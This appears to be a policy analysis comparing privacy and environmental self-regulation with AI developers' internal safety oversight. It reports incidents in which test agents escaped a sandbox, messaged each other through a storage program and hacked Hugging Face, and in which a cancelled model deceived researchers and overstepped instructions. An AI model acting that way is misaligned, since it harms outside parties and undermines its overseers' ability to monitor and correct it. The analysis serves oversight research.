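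The result applies only partly to privacy. When a bank takes too much risk, its own shareholders lose money, so a risk officer can argue for caution on their behalf. When an app uploads the address books of people who have never used it, it mostly harms those people, so a privacy officer has to rely on fines and bad publicity to make the same argument. An AI safety chief is somewhere in between, because a serious accident could ruin the company, but outsiders would bear most of the damage. Ellul and Yerramilli were also able to study a crisis that tested every bank at once, which made it easier to tell strong risk management from good luck.

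### Promises to self-regulate

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to self-regulation in return for lighter penalties. Short and Toffel checked whether these facilities then improved their compliance compared with similar facilities.

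Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records, which most needed self-regulation, were less likely to follow through.

These results bear mainly on the last step, whether a company acts on what it knows. They favor Coglianese and Lazer over the bleakest reading of Edelman, because a promise that began as a symbol could lead to real changes under outside scrutiny. A privacy regulator that mostly waits for complaints provides much less of that scrutiny. The AI companies that signed the 2026 accord also made their promises voluntarily, but no inspectors visit them as the environmental agency's did. It is also much harder for an outsider to tell whether a company has tested a model properly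 than to measure what comes out of a chimney.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, just as companies under FTC orders choose and pay their assessors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and a colleague worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, picked at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

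For those plants, the experiment changed the auditor's job in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to some plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The researchers also measured pollution themselves at both groups of plants. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

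The new rules applied to randomly chosen plants, so a difference in management or attitude can't easily explain the result. The experiment covers the third and fourth steps together, because auditors reported problems they had previously hidden and plants responded. It provides little evidence about recognition, since the old auditors could already measure smoke well. It also tested all the changes together. Randomly assigning auditors and paying them centrally might have achieved less without the repeat measurements, so a reformer who copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same effect.

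Increasing the number of ordinary inspections had much less effect. In a second experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers and the regulator doubled the inspection rate at some plants, and compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections were assigned to plants at random and found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's inspectors did when they could choose which plants to visit.

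The Gujarat result makes it more plausible that PwC's report was favorable partly because of how Facebook chose and paid PwC. But even an honest auditor can approve a bad program if the company wrote the list of things to check. The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, so a truthful report put them at risk. A truthful report to a body without that power might change nothing.

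The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. Technicians who sample the same chimney can compare numbers, but reviewers of a privacy program or an AI model may disagree in good faith about what counts as a serious problem. Researchers could get around this by planting a known flaw, such as a test app that collects data it shouldn't, and checking whether the auditor reports it.

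## What AI developers' own oversight has caught and missed

There is no Gujarat experiment for AI developers. What outsiders know about their oversight comes from the companies' own policies and reports, a few outside reviews, lawsuits and leaks to the press. Much of it appeared after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions.)

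### Who can hold back a model

On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than a data protection officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts assess the catastrophic risks of its models in a Risk Report published every three to six months. Colleagues check the draft for gaps, and then the chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts and receives complaints that the company has broken the policy.

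This officer's approval is required, whereas a data protection officer can only advise. But the policy doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and its governance rules don't protect the officer from dismissal. An officer who wanted to hold back a valuable model would depend heavily on the chief executive's willingness to accept that decision.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. The decision needs their approval only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that competitors already create. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats this as a special case. In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve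 the reviewers.

Without such a request, Anthropic has to get an outside review only when a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Another firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it in a year when its safety judgments were wrong.

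Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees also receive the full Risk Report and could notice if the public version were misleading. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels, an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns. Anthropic promises to investigate and document each reported breach, but it doesn't promise to publish these records, so outsiders can't tell how often staff use the channels or what happens afterward.

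The company also writes the rules that the officer applies. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now promises only what it expects to achieve alone and lists stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but the officer now has a weaker promise to enforce.

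The other developers also keep the main decisions inside the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results and made recommendations. Management could reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw those decisions. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils approved the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and would not release one that posed a high risk.

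An organization chart may not show who makes the decisions. OpenAI employees said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't closely involved. This account comes from a Chinese summary of a New York Times article, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) ("US media: OpenAI had staff warnings before its AI lost control, but leaders chose to ignore them").

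### California's law and its first year

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature left out much of an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed, including a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. The developer therefore still decides most of what its framework contains.

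The state can enforce SB 53 only if it learns of violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general dependent on news reports, tips from insiders and suspicion. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of insiders the law protects. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on weaker or more general laws.

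The most thorough study of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment. Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies get the means to check it. A year after the law passed, they were still advising California on which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They also think the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. On this evidence, California has so far relied more on companies' own risk management than on checking it.

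The study gives guidance on carrying out the law and supports its general approach. Some of its contributors now work for organizations with a stake in the result: one writer at Anthropic, another at the state's emergency services office, and an adviser at OpenAI.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

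### European powers and White House deadlines

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act. The safety chapter requires signers to divide responsibility for serious risks among named people. A board committee or similar body oversees the risks, and senior executives are responsible for managing them. Someone who doesn't run the business that creates the risks supports and monitors how they are managed, and an internal or external auditor provides assurance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

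Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the company to fix a problem, including by taking the model off the market. A privacy regulator has comparable powers over a company's use of data, but none of the assessors in the Facebook case had such powers.

These powers may be hard to use well. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mainly objects that the code lets developers decide what counts as a good enough justification for their choices. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its GPT-6 Astra model could be, for instance, it counted each refusal to do a task as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done it. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could make a model with the same abilities look safer by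 counting refusals as failures.

In the United States, the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to these dates, as Stan reports:

- by December 31, 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls
- by January 31, 2027, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

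The companies can meet the first deadline by hiring people. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the board meeting is only a goal. The accord calls for giving the oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking other systems, according to Duball, but the companies decide how much power is enough.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that set off the latest push for AI safety measures began as a safety test. OpenAI tested how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model meant only for internal research. The company ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what they could do. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face because they were trying to solve the test.

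The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. The third main account, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), relies on internal emails and employee interviews. The table combines all three accounts.

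| When | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warned top executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests properly | The New York Times |
| May 2026 | Agents used Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to send each other messages | OpenAI |
| Early July | Agents broke into Artifactory and caused an outage | OpenAI |
| July | Agents used another flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face | OpenAI |
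| Days later | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | California, citing OpenAI |

OpenAI also says it detected and investigated the agents' behavior. The company and the state may be referring to different moments, but in both accounts, OpenAI did not stop the attack in time to protect Hugging Face.

Oversight failed first because the people responsible couldn't see enough of what the agents were doing. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. If that is right, the company already had a tool that could detect the problem but hadn't used it where its most capable model was running. A privacy team makes the same mistake if it carefully reviews new products but never looks at the experiments engineers run on customer data. In October 2026, an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found gaps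 in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then expanded that monitoring.

Critics think METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, is too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports METR's reply that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from the leading developers. Some such ties are hard to avoid because so few people have the skills for this work.

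Another weakness may affect the whole industry. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mostly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. AI monitors can read far more than people can, but if they share a blind spot with the model they watch, adding another monitor of the same kind won't help much.

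### Signs in May and early July

OpenAI had at least two chances to recognize the danger before the attack. In May its agents were using a storage program as a messaging service, and in early July they broke into the same program and took it down. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. The outage could have looked like an ordinary technical fault, and the staff who fixed it may not have been the people who would ask whether a model had caused it. OpenAI also points out that communication between agents isn't always a problem.

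Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. California similarly alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" them. The remedy depends on which it did. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, better monitoring and a central place to report odd events should help. If they understood the signs and carried on, more monitoring would mostly give the same managers more warnings to ignore. The public evidence doesn't settle this for the events of May and July.

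OpenAI's plan mainly deals with missed warning signs. The company says it is strengthening the security of its research systems, using software to monitor the reasoning its models write down as they work, testing its defenses regularly and putting one team in charge of responding to incidents. These steps are sensible, but so far most of the evidence that OpenAI is taking them comes from OpenAI.

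### Warnings that reached the top

OpenAI's response to the two employees' warning was a clearer failure to act. They wrote to top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to measure what the models could do or to keep them secure. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees told the Times that no additional security measures followed, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

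The warning is well documented, because reporters saw the messages. The evidence that nothing changed is weaker, since it comes from two anonymous employees who might not have known about every measure. Better monitoring also might not have stopped the agents. Still, the employees had identified the weakness that later mattered and reported it to people with the authority to fix it. Sandy Parakilas had described much the same experience at Facebook, where he urged executives to audit outside developers years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

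OpenAI employees had been warning managers about the company's security practices for years, some of them before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Any large company receives many warnings, and after a disaster reporters look for the ones that came true. To judge how well OpenAI listened, we would need to know how many similar warnings it acted on.

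Independent researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, the company's code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. They said OpenAI initially dismissed their report. Unlike the two employees, these researchers weren't asking OpenAI to delay a product, so pressure to launch can't fully explain the response.

AI ethics staff had described the same conflict with launch dates in interviews several years earlier. In this case, employees were warning about models that could hack, and the developer still put the launch date first.

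### Releases that changed

OpenAI's clearest success came in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what people asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, it didn't follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

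All four steps of oversight worked in this case. Testers saw the behavior and recognized it as dangerous, the information reached people with authority, and they canceled a release that OpenAI had expected to be a major improvement. Giving up such a model suggests that the oversight was more than a formality. But OpenAI was under intense pressure by then. The Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier, and the company was about to join the White House accord. It also still had new products to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month. The episode shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but not whether they would have done so a year earlier.

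OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra despite finding beforehand that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor and a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. As Martino Lena recounts, the company treated the model's good behavior as the main safeguard and promised not to accept any further loss of monitorability. The overseers had recognized the problem, it was on record, and management knew about it. The decision to release may still have been reasonable. A model that deceives its testers is easier to reject than one that has only become harder to check, even though deception is easier to miss in a model that is hard to check.

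Anthropic has both added safeguards and loosened commitments after its own reviews. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make dangerous weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections against misuse and theft. The current version of its policy still commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving these protections. Adding them changed the product but didn't require Anthropic to give up the release.

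In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the level of skill in AI research that would have required a fuller safety case. It admitted that this level was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. Later that month, it replaced the policy with the one that makes fewer promises that apply regardless of what competitors do.

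Anthropic had also reviewed its first year under the original policy and found a few lapses, which it lists in its record of changes (Anthropic, 2023). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests hadn't used basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Few companies publish such failures, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But Anthropic relaxed a requirement after missing it, which would be a bad habit if the requirement were more important.

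Outside checks before a release also depend on what the developer chooses to allow. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, until after launch. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Those evaluators could see far more than someone who tests a finished model, but the earlier decision shows how easily a company can withhold access it isn't required to give.

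Successful reviews rarely become public. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public only because The Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI then confirmed the story. Developers have little reason to announce how dangerous an earlier version of a model was. The public record therefore probably understates how well oversight catches routine problems, and it offers very little evidence about problems that nobody has found.

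### When the danger is inside the company

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale, so a review before release couldn't have stopped it. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from one product, but a developer can keep using a cancelled model in its own research. Jain said OpenAI also wanted development inside the company to be safe. According to the Chinese summary of the Times article, the company had also paused training of its most advanced models. Pausing training also addresses risks that remain after a launch is cancelled.

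Under Anthropic's policy, if the company determines that an internal model could pose much greater risks than any model it has publicly analyzed, by acting against the company's wishes or automating research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This is better than reviewing only products, but agents could do a lot of harm in 30 days, and the period begins only once Anthropic has recognized the danger.

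The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. The state also alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are drastically more advanced than those on the market and can do far more without human intervention. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing development or release to make its models safer, even in cases its commitments don't cover.

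The quotation shows that at least some people who have worked at OpenAI recognize the danger, but not how widespread their view is or whether they know all the safeguards. If management holds the models back, the same fears could become evidence that oversight worked.

### Lawsuits and what OpenAI says in reply

California claims that the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern. According to its complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It blames a culture of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety.

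The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the public part of the case doesn't establish how serious most of the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran. As with data breaches, a company that counts carefully will also report more incidents than one that doesn't look. The allegation about broken policies raises more doubt about the value of internal oversight, because overseers are supposed to enforce those policies.

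SB 53 also seems designed for this allegation, if the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework. The first page of the state's complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, also describes the lawsuit as a public nuisance case. Unfair competition claims can rest on violations of other laws, so SB 53 may still play a part.

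The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a court agrees, OpenAI will have refused to supply what the state needed in California's first large test of verification. Johnson asked OpenAI for comment on the day the state sued but reported no answer. The closest thing to a defense is OpenAI's August technical report, in which the company describes the models' actions as unintended and the test environment as secure and isolated. The state calls the environment "flawed and exploitable".

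Three other developers, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have disclosed that models escaped from test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the Chinese account. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that four advocacy groups sued these three companies, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12, asking a court to halt the development of new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges several incidents, including that an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health database and that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

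The advocacy groups chose their examples to win a case, and the examples don't show which of the four steps failed at each company. But they make it unlikely that OpenAI was the only developer whose overseers couldn't see what its agents were doing. It is more encouraging that Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed incidents themselves, though some of the disclosures came after the Hugging Face attack had prompted developers to look for incidents.

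In September OpenAI proposed a common way for developers to report such incidents, after identifying six new ones of its own. Outside auditors would examine the more complicated cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' efforts but told Curi that they depended only on goodwill, which he didn't think was enough. If every developer reported incidents in the same way, outsiders could compare companies, but a company that expects to look bad could decline to take part.

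## Where the comparison with privacy holds and where it fails

Until AI developers report incidents in a common way, the best evidence on how internal oversight usually turns out comes from privacy. That evidence is a good guide only if the jobs are alike. The table compares the two main privacy roles with a safety officer at an AI developer. Where developers differ, it uses Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because Anthropic's policy describes that role in detail.

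| | DPO | American CPO | AI safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to appoint | Yes, for public bodies and for companies whose core business is large-scale monitoring or sensitive data | None outside a few sectors such as health care | No general duty; the EU's voluntary code asks signers to name responsible people |
| Protection from dismissal | The company may not dismiss a DPO for doing the job | Usually none | None for the post; California protects some safety staff who report serious risks |
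| Access to information | The law requires timely involvement and access to data | Whatever the company grants | Whatever the company grants |
| Power to stop a launch | None | Only if the chief executive grants it | At Anthropic, the officer and the chief executive must both approve; elsewhere, managers or internal councils decide |
| Outside regulator | Data protection authorities, which can impose fines and bans | The FTC and state attorneys general | The European Commission and some states, but no dedicated federal regulator |
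| Duty to document rejected advice | None, though EU guidance recommends it | No general duty | No general duty |

An AI safety officer's position is closest to a CPO's, because the company creates the post, decides what the officer sees and can end the appointment. The evidence about CPOs should therefore carry over better than the surveys of DPOs. Anthropic's officer also has to approve releases, a power that neither privacy role comes with. But that power rests on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite, and did in February 2026, whereas a DPO's protections are set by Article 38 of the GDPR, which an employer can't change.

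None of the three roles comes with a general duty to record rejected advice. AI developers could keep such a record with little effort, since they make far fewer major release decisions than the 1,200 product reviews Meta says it does each month.

### Differences that favor AI oversight

More than 700,000 European organizations have registered a data protection officer, and regulators can closely examine only a tiny share of them. Only six companies signed the White House accord. An agency with a few dozen specialists could keep some of them at each company all year, which could give it the access and expertise that Coglianese and Lazer think a regulator needs. The small number of developers therefore makes serious outside checking feasible, although no government has yet set up anything like this.

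The small number of companies also affects which privacy evidence is relevant. Many data protection officers work part time or serve several organizations, so averages from the European surveys are a poor guide to OpenAI or Google. Facebook's less encouraging record under its FTC orders is a much closer match.

Many AI safety staff chose the field because they feared what advanced AI could do. They should be better at recognizing danger than people assigned to compliance, and less willing to keep quiet about it. But most of Waldman's privacy professionals meant well too, and OpenAI's executives went ahead even though two employees had warned about poorly monitored tests. Commitment therefore helps with the middle steps of oversight and much less with the last.

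Not everyone who checks a model is a dedicated safety reviewer, either. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who test a model during training are often also building it. They have strong incentives to develop and release it quickly, and may unintentionally play down worrying results.

The biggest advantage of AI oversight over privacy oversight is that testers can measure some of the risks. They can give a model 100 hacking tasks, count how many it completes and let an outsider repeat the test. Nobody can measure in this way the harm to people whose phone numbers an app has copied from a friend's address book. Repeat measurements helped make auditors in Gujarat more honest, so this difference makes real oversight more likely. It also makes a warning harder to dismiss, as when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior in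 tests.

Test results can still mislead. Schuett notes that developers may not test for a particular ability, and that a model may behave differently in the real world than in a laboratory. Most tests also record only what a model does, so a model capable of deception could hide what it can do. Tests of a model also don't assess the company around it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that someone can steal a model even if it refuses every dangerous request.

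### Differences that count against it

A privacy officer regularly sees complaints and data leaks that show which warnings were right. A safety officer may be warning about something that has never happened. Suppose an officer objects to ten releases, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the company overrules every objection. The chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The officer assessed all ten risks correctly but will most likely look like an alarmist, and executives will have learned to ignore the next warning.

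The severity of the potential harm helps AI oversight, because a disaster could ruin the company, which gives executives a reason to listen that privacy officers can seldom offer. Smaller accidents also help, since they show what can go wrong without doing unbearable damage. On balance, the difference in harm still puts AI oversight at a disadvantage, partly because the standard for success is higher. A privacy program does a lot of good if it prevents half of all violations, but a safety program that stops only half of all catastrophic releases still allows catastrophes.

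Standards for AI safety are also less settled than those for privacy. DPOs can consult eight years of guidance, fines and court rulings on the GDPR. Schuett found no established methods for auditing frontier AI and expected new ones to go out of date quickly. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) names ambiguous definitions of AI safety as an obstacle to governing it. Vague rules helped some privacy officers gain influence, but mainly where outsiders kept challenging the companies. Without that pressure, a company can set its own standards, as Facebook did for PwC, and oversight is more likely to become paperwork.

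Outside reviews go out of date quickly because new models come out so often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model is released about every 110 days. At that rate, three models would appear between yearly audits and six or seven between FTC-ordered assessments, which take place every two years. Releases can come even faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned its successor for October. Threats also change quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

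This problem is worst for tests of the models themselves. The rules about who may approve a release change slowly, so a yearly audit can check them well enough. For sudden problems, Gomez and colleagues recommend rapid reviews that give a limited answer within six to eight weeks, which is still about half the time between major model releases.

Competition to release models is probably the most damaging difference, because it gives everyone involved a reason to find that a model is safe enough. An app that drops the address-book upload might grow more slowly, but a company that holds back a model can permanently lose customers to a rival. Schuett worries that staff who face such losses will follow their company's safety framework only superficially. He also points out that haste can be expensive, since Alphabet's shares lost 9%, or $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in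 a public demonstration. A safety officer could cite that case to argue for delaying a release, but mainly when the model has flaws that customers would notice.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade examined eleven compliance failures in other industries, including Cambridge Analytica and Boeing's 737 MAX. They found that putting rapid innovation and market dominance ahead of safety was one of the most prominent risks. Some companies' executives had never committed to compliance. Others had good policies, but their procedures and training didn't match them, or an employee or automated system didn't follow the procedures. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how many companies had the same priorities but avoided such failures.

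The two OpenAI employees' experience suggests that innovation and safety do conflict. Duball reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied any such conflict after the White House meeting in September 2026.

### Safety work as an argument against regulation

A developer can benefit from safety work that catches no problems, because the work supports the claim that regulation is unnecessary. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu to describe two ways protective technology can help a company avoid regulation. One is to take the company's conduct outside an existing law. Encryption, for example, protects users' messages, but it can also spare the company the cost of answering government demands for them.

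The other is to influence which laws governments pass, and Yew and Judge put AI safety evaluations in this category. When California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the newness of evaluation science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." In 2023, OpenAI had suggested that governments focus on helping such evaluations mature. Yew and Judge think arguments like these steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

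Edelman described something similar when employers' grievance procedures came to count as evidence of fair treatment. But Yew and Judge rely mostly on company statements and legal analysis, so they show that safety practices can serve this purpose, not how much the practices have weakened any law. They also don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people. The companies had a point about the science, since Schuett, who wants regulation, also considers the methods immature. Ziosi and her co-authors start from the same uncertainty but support a law that makes companies disclose evidence now, so that legislators can write better rules later.

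The White House accord fits Yew and Judge's argument rather well. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Duball, President Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. But Trump already opposes federal AI legislation, so the companies' internal oversight may have helped him justify his position more than it shaped it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a stronger California law, which also fits the argument badly, although by then the Hugging Face attack had made some kind of regulation more likely.

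### A third line that reports to the board

Schuett agrees that developers shouldn't grade their own homework, but he thinks companies can do a lot to check themselves better. He recommends an arrangement that most listed companies already use, the Three Lines Model. At an AI developer, it would work roughly like this:

1. Researchers and product teams build the models and are responsible for managing the risks.
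2. Safety and compliance staff advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing their jobs, and report directly to the board.

A DPO, a CPO and Anthropic's officer belong mainly in the second group. DPOs who write their company's impact assessments also do the first group's work. In Schuett's scheme, a chief risk officer tells the board how big the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate.

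The board needs this second opinion because most directors work part time and depend on what executives tell them. Schuett cites OpenAI's board as a warning. It fired Sam Altman in 2023, and its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that nobody can say what internal auditors would have changed there.

Internal auditors could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company was complying only in form, and they could take confidential reports from employees. An internal auditor could have passed the two OpenAI employees' warning on to the board, though the board might have sided with the executives.

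Schuett sees three main limits to internal audit: it slows decisions, senior managers find informal ways to influence it, and few people know both AI and auditing. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but the link may exist because well-run companies have better auditors. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, so he had no direct evidence. He also says the first developer to create one would get most of the public relations benefit, a point that Yew and Judge could easily use against him.

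Gomez and colleagues want auditors to examine the models, the security and monitoring systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. Auditing the decision-making is the cheapest and least disruptive of the three, but it can miss a great deal. An auditor who read only documents could have approved the credit-reporting company Equifax before its huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it hadn't patched a vulnerability it knew about.

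They favor an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The insider can see secrets that the company wouldn't share, and the outsiders add expertise and credibility. Auditors from the safety team would have to wait before checking controls they had helped design. This is a sensible compromise, but it mainly improves reporting, and the board still has to be willing to overrule the chief executive. Schuett doesn't think voluntary adoption is enough and expects governments will eventually have to regulate.

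### The auditors promised for December 2026

The six companies' promise to hire external auditors by December 31 is the first test of these ideas on a larger scale. It comes from an agreement that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The table shows how much the announcements had revealed by early December.

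| Question | Known | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Each company hires its own | Who pays, and whether anyone outside must approve the choice |
| Whose criteria does the auditor apply? | The accord sets broad requirements, and each company will have its own internal standards | Whether the auditor must also use an outside standard |
| What may the auditor see? | Only the general purpose of the job | Access to unreleased models, test records and staff |
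| Who reads the report? | An independent board committee is to review compliance | Whether the government or the public gets a copy |
| What follows a bad finding? | The internal team checks that the company fixes problems | Any deadline, penalty or delay to a launch |

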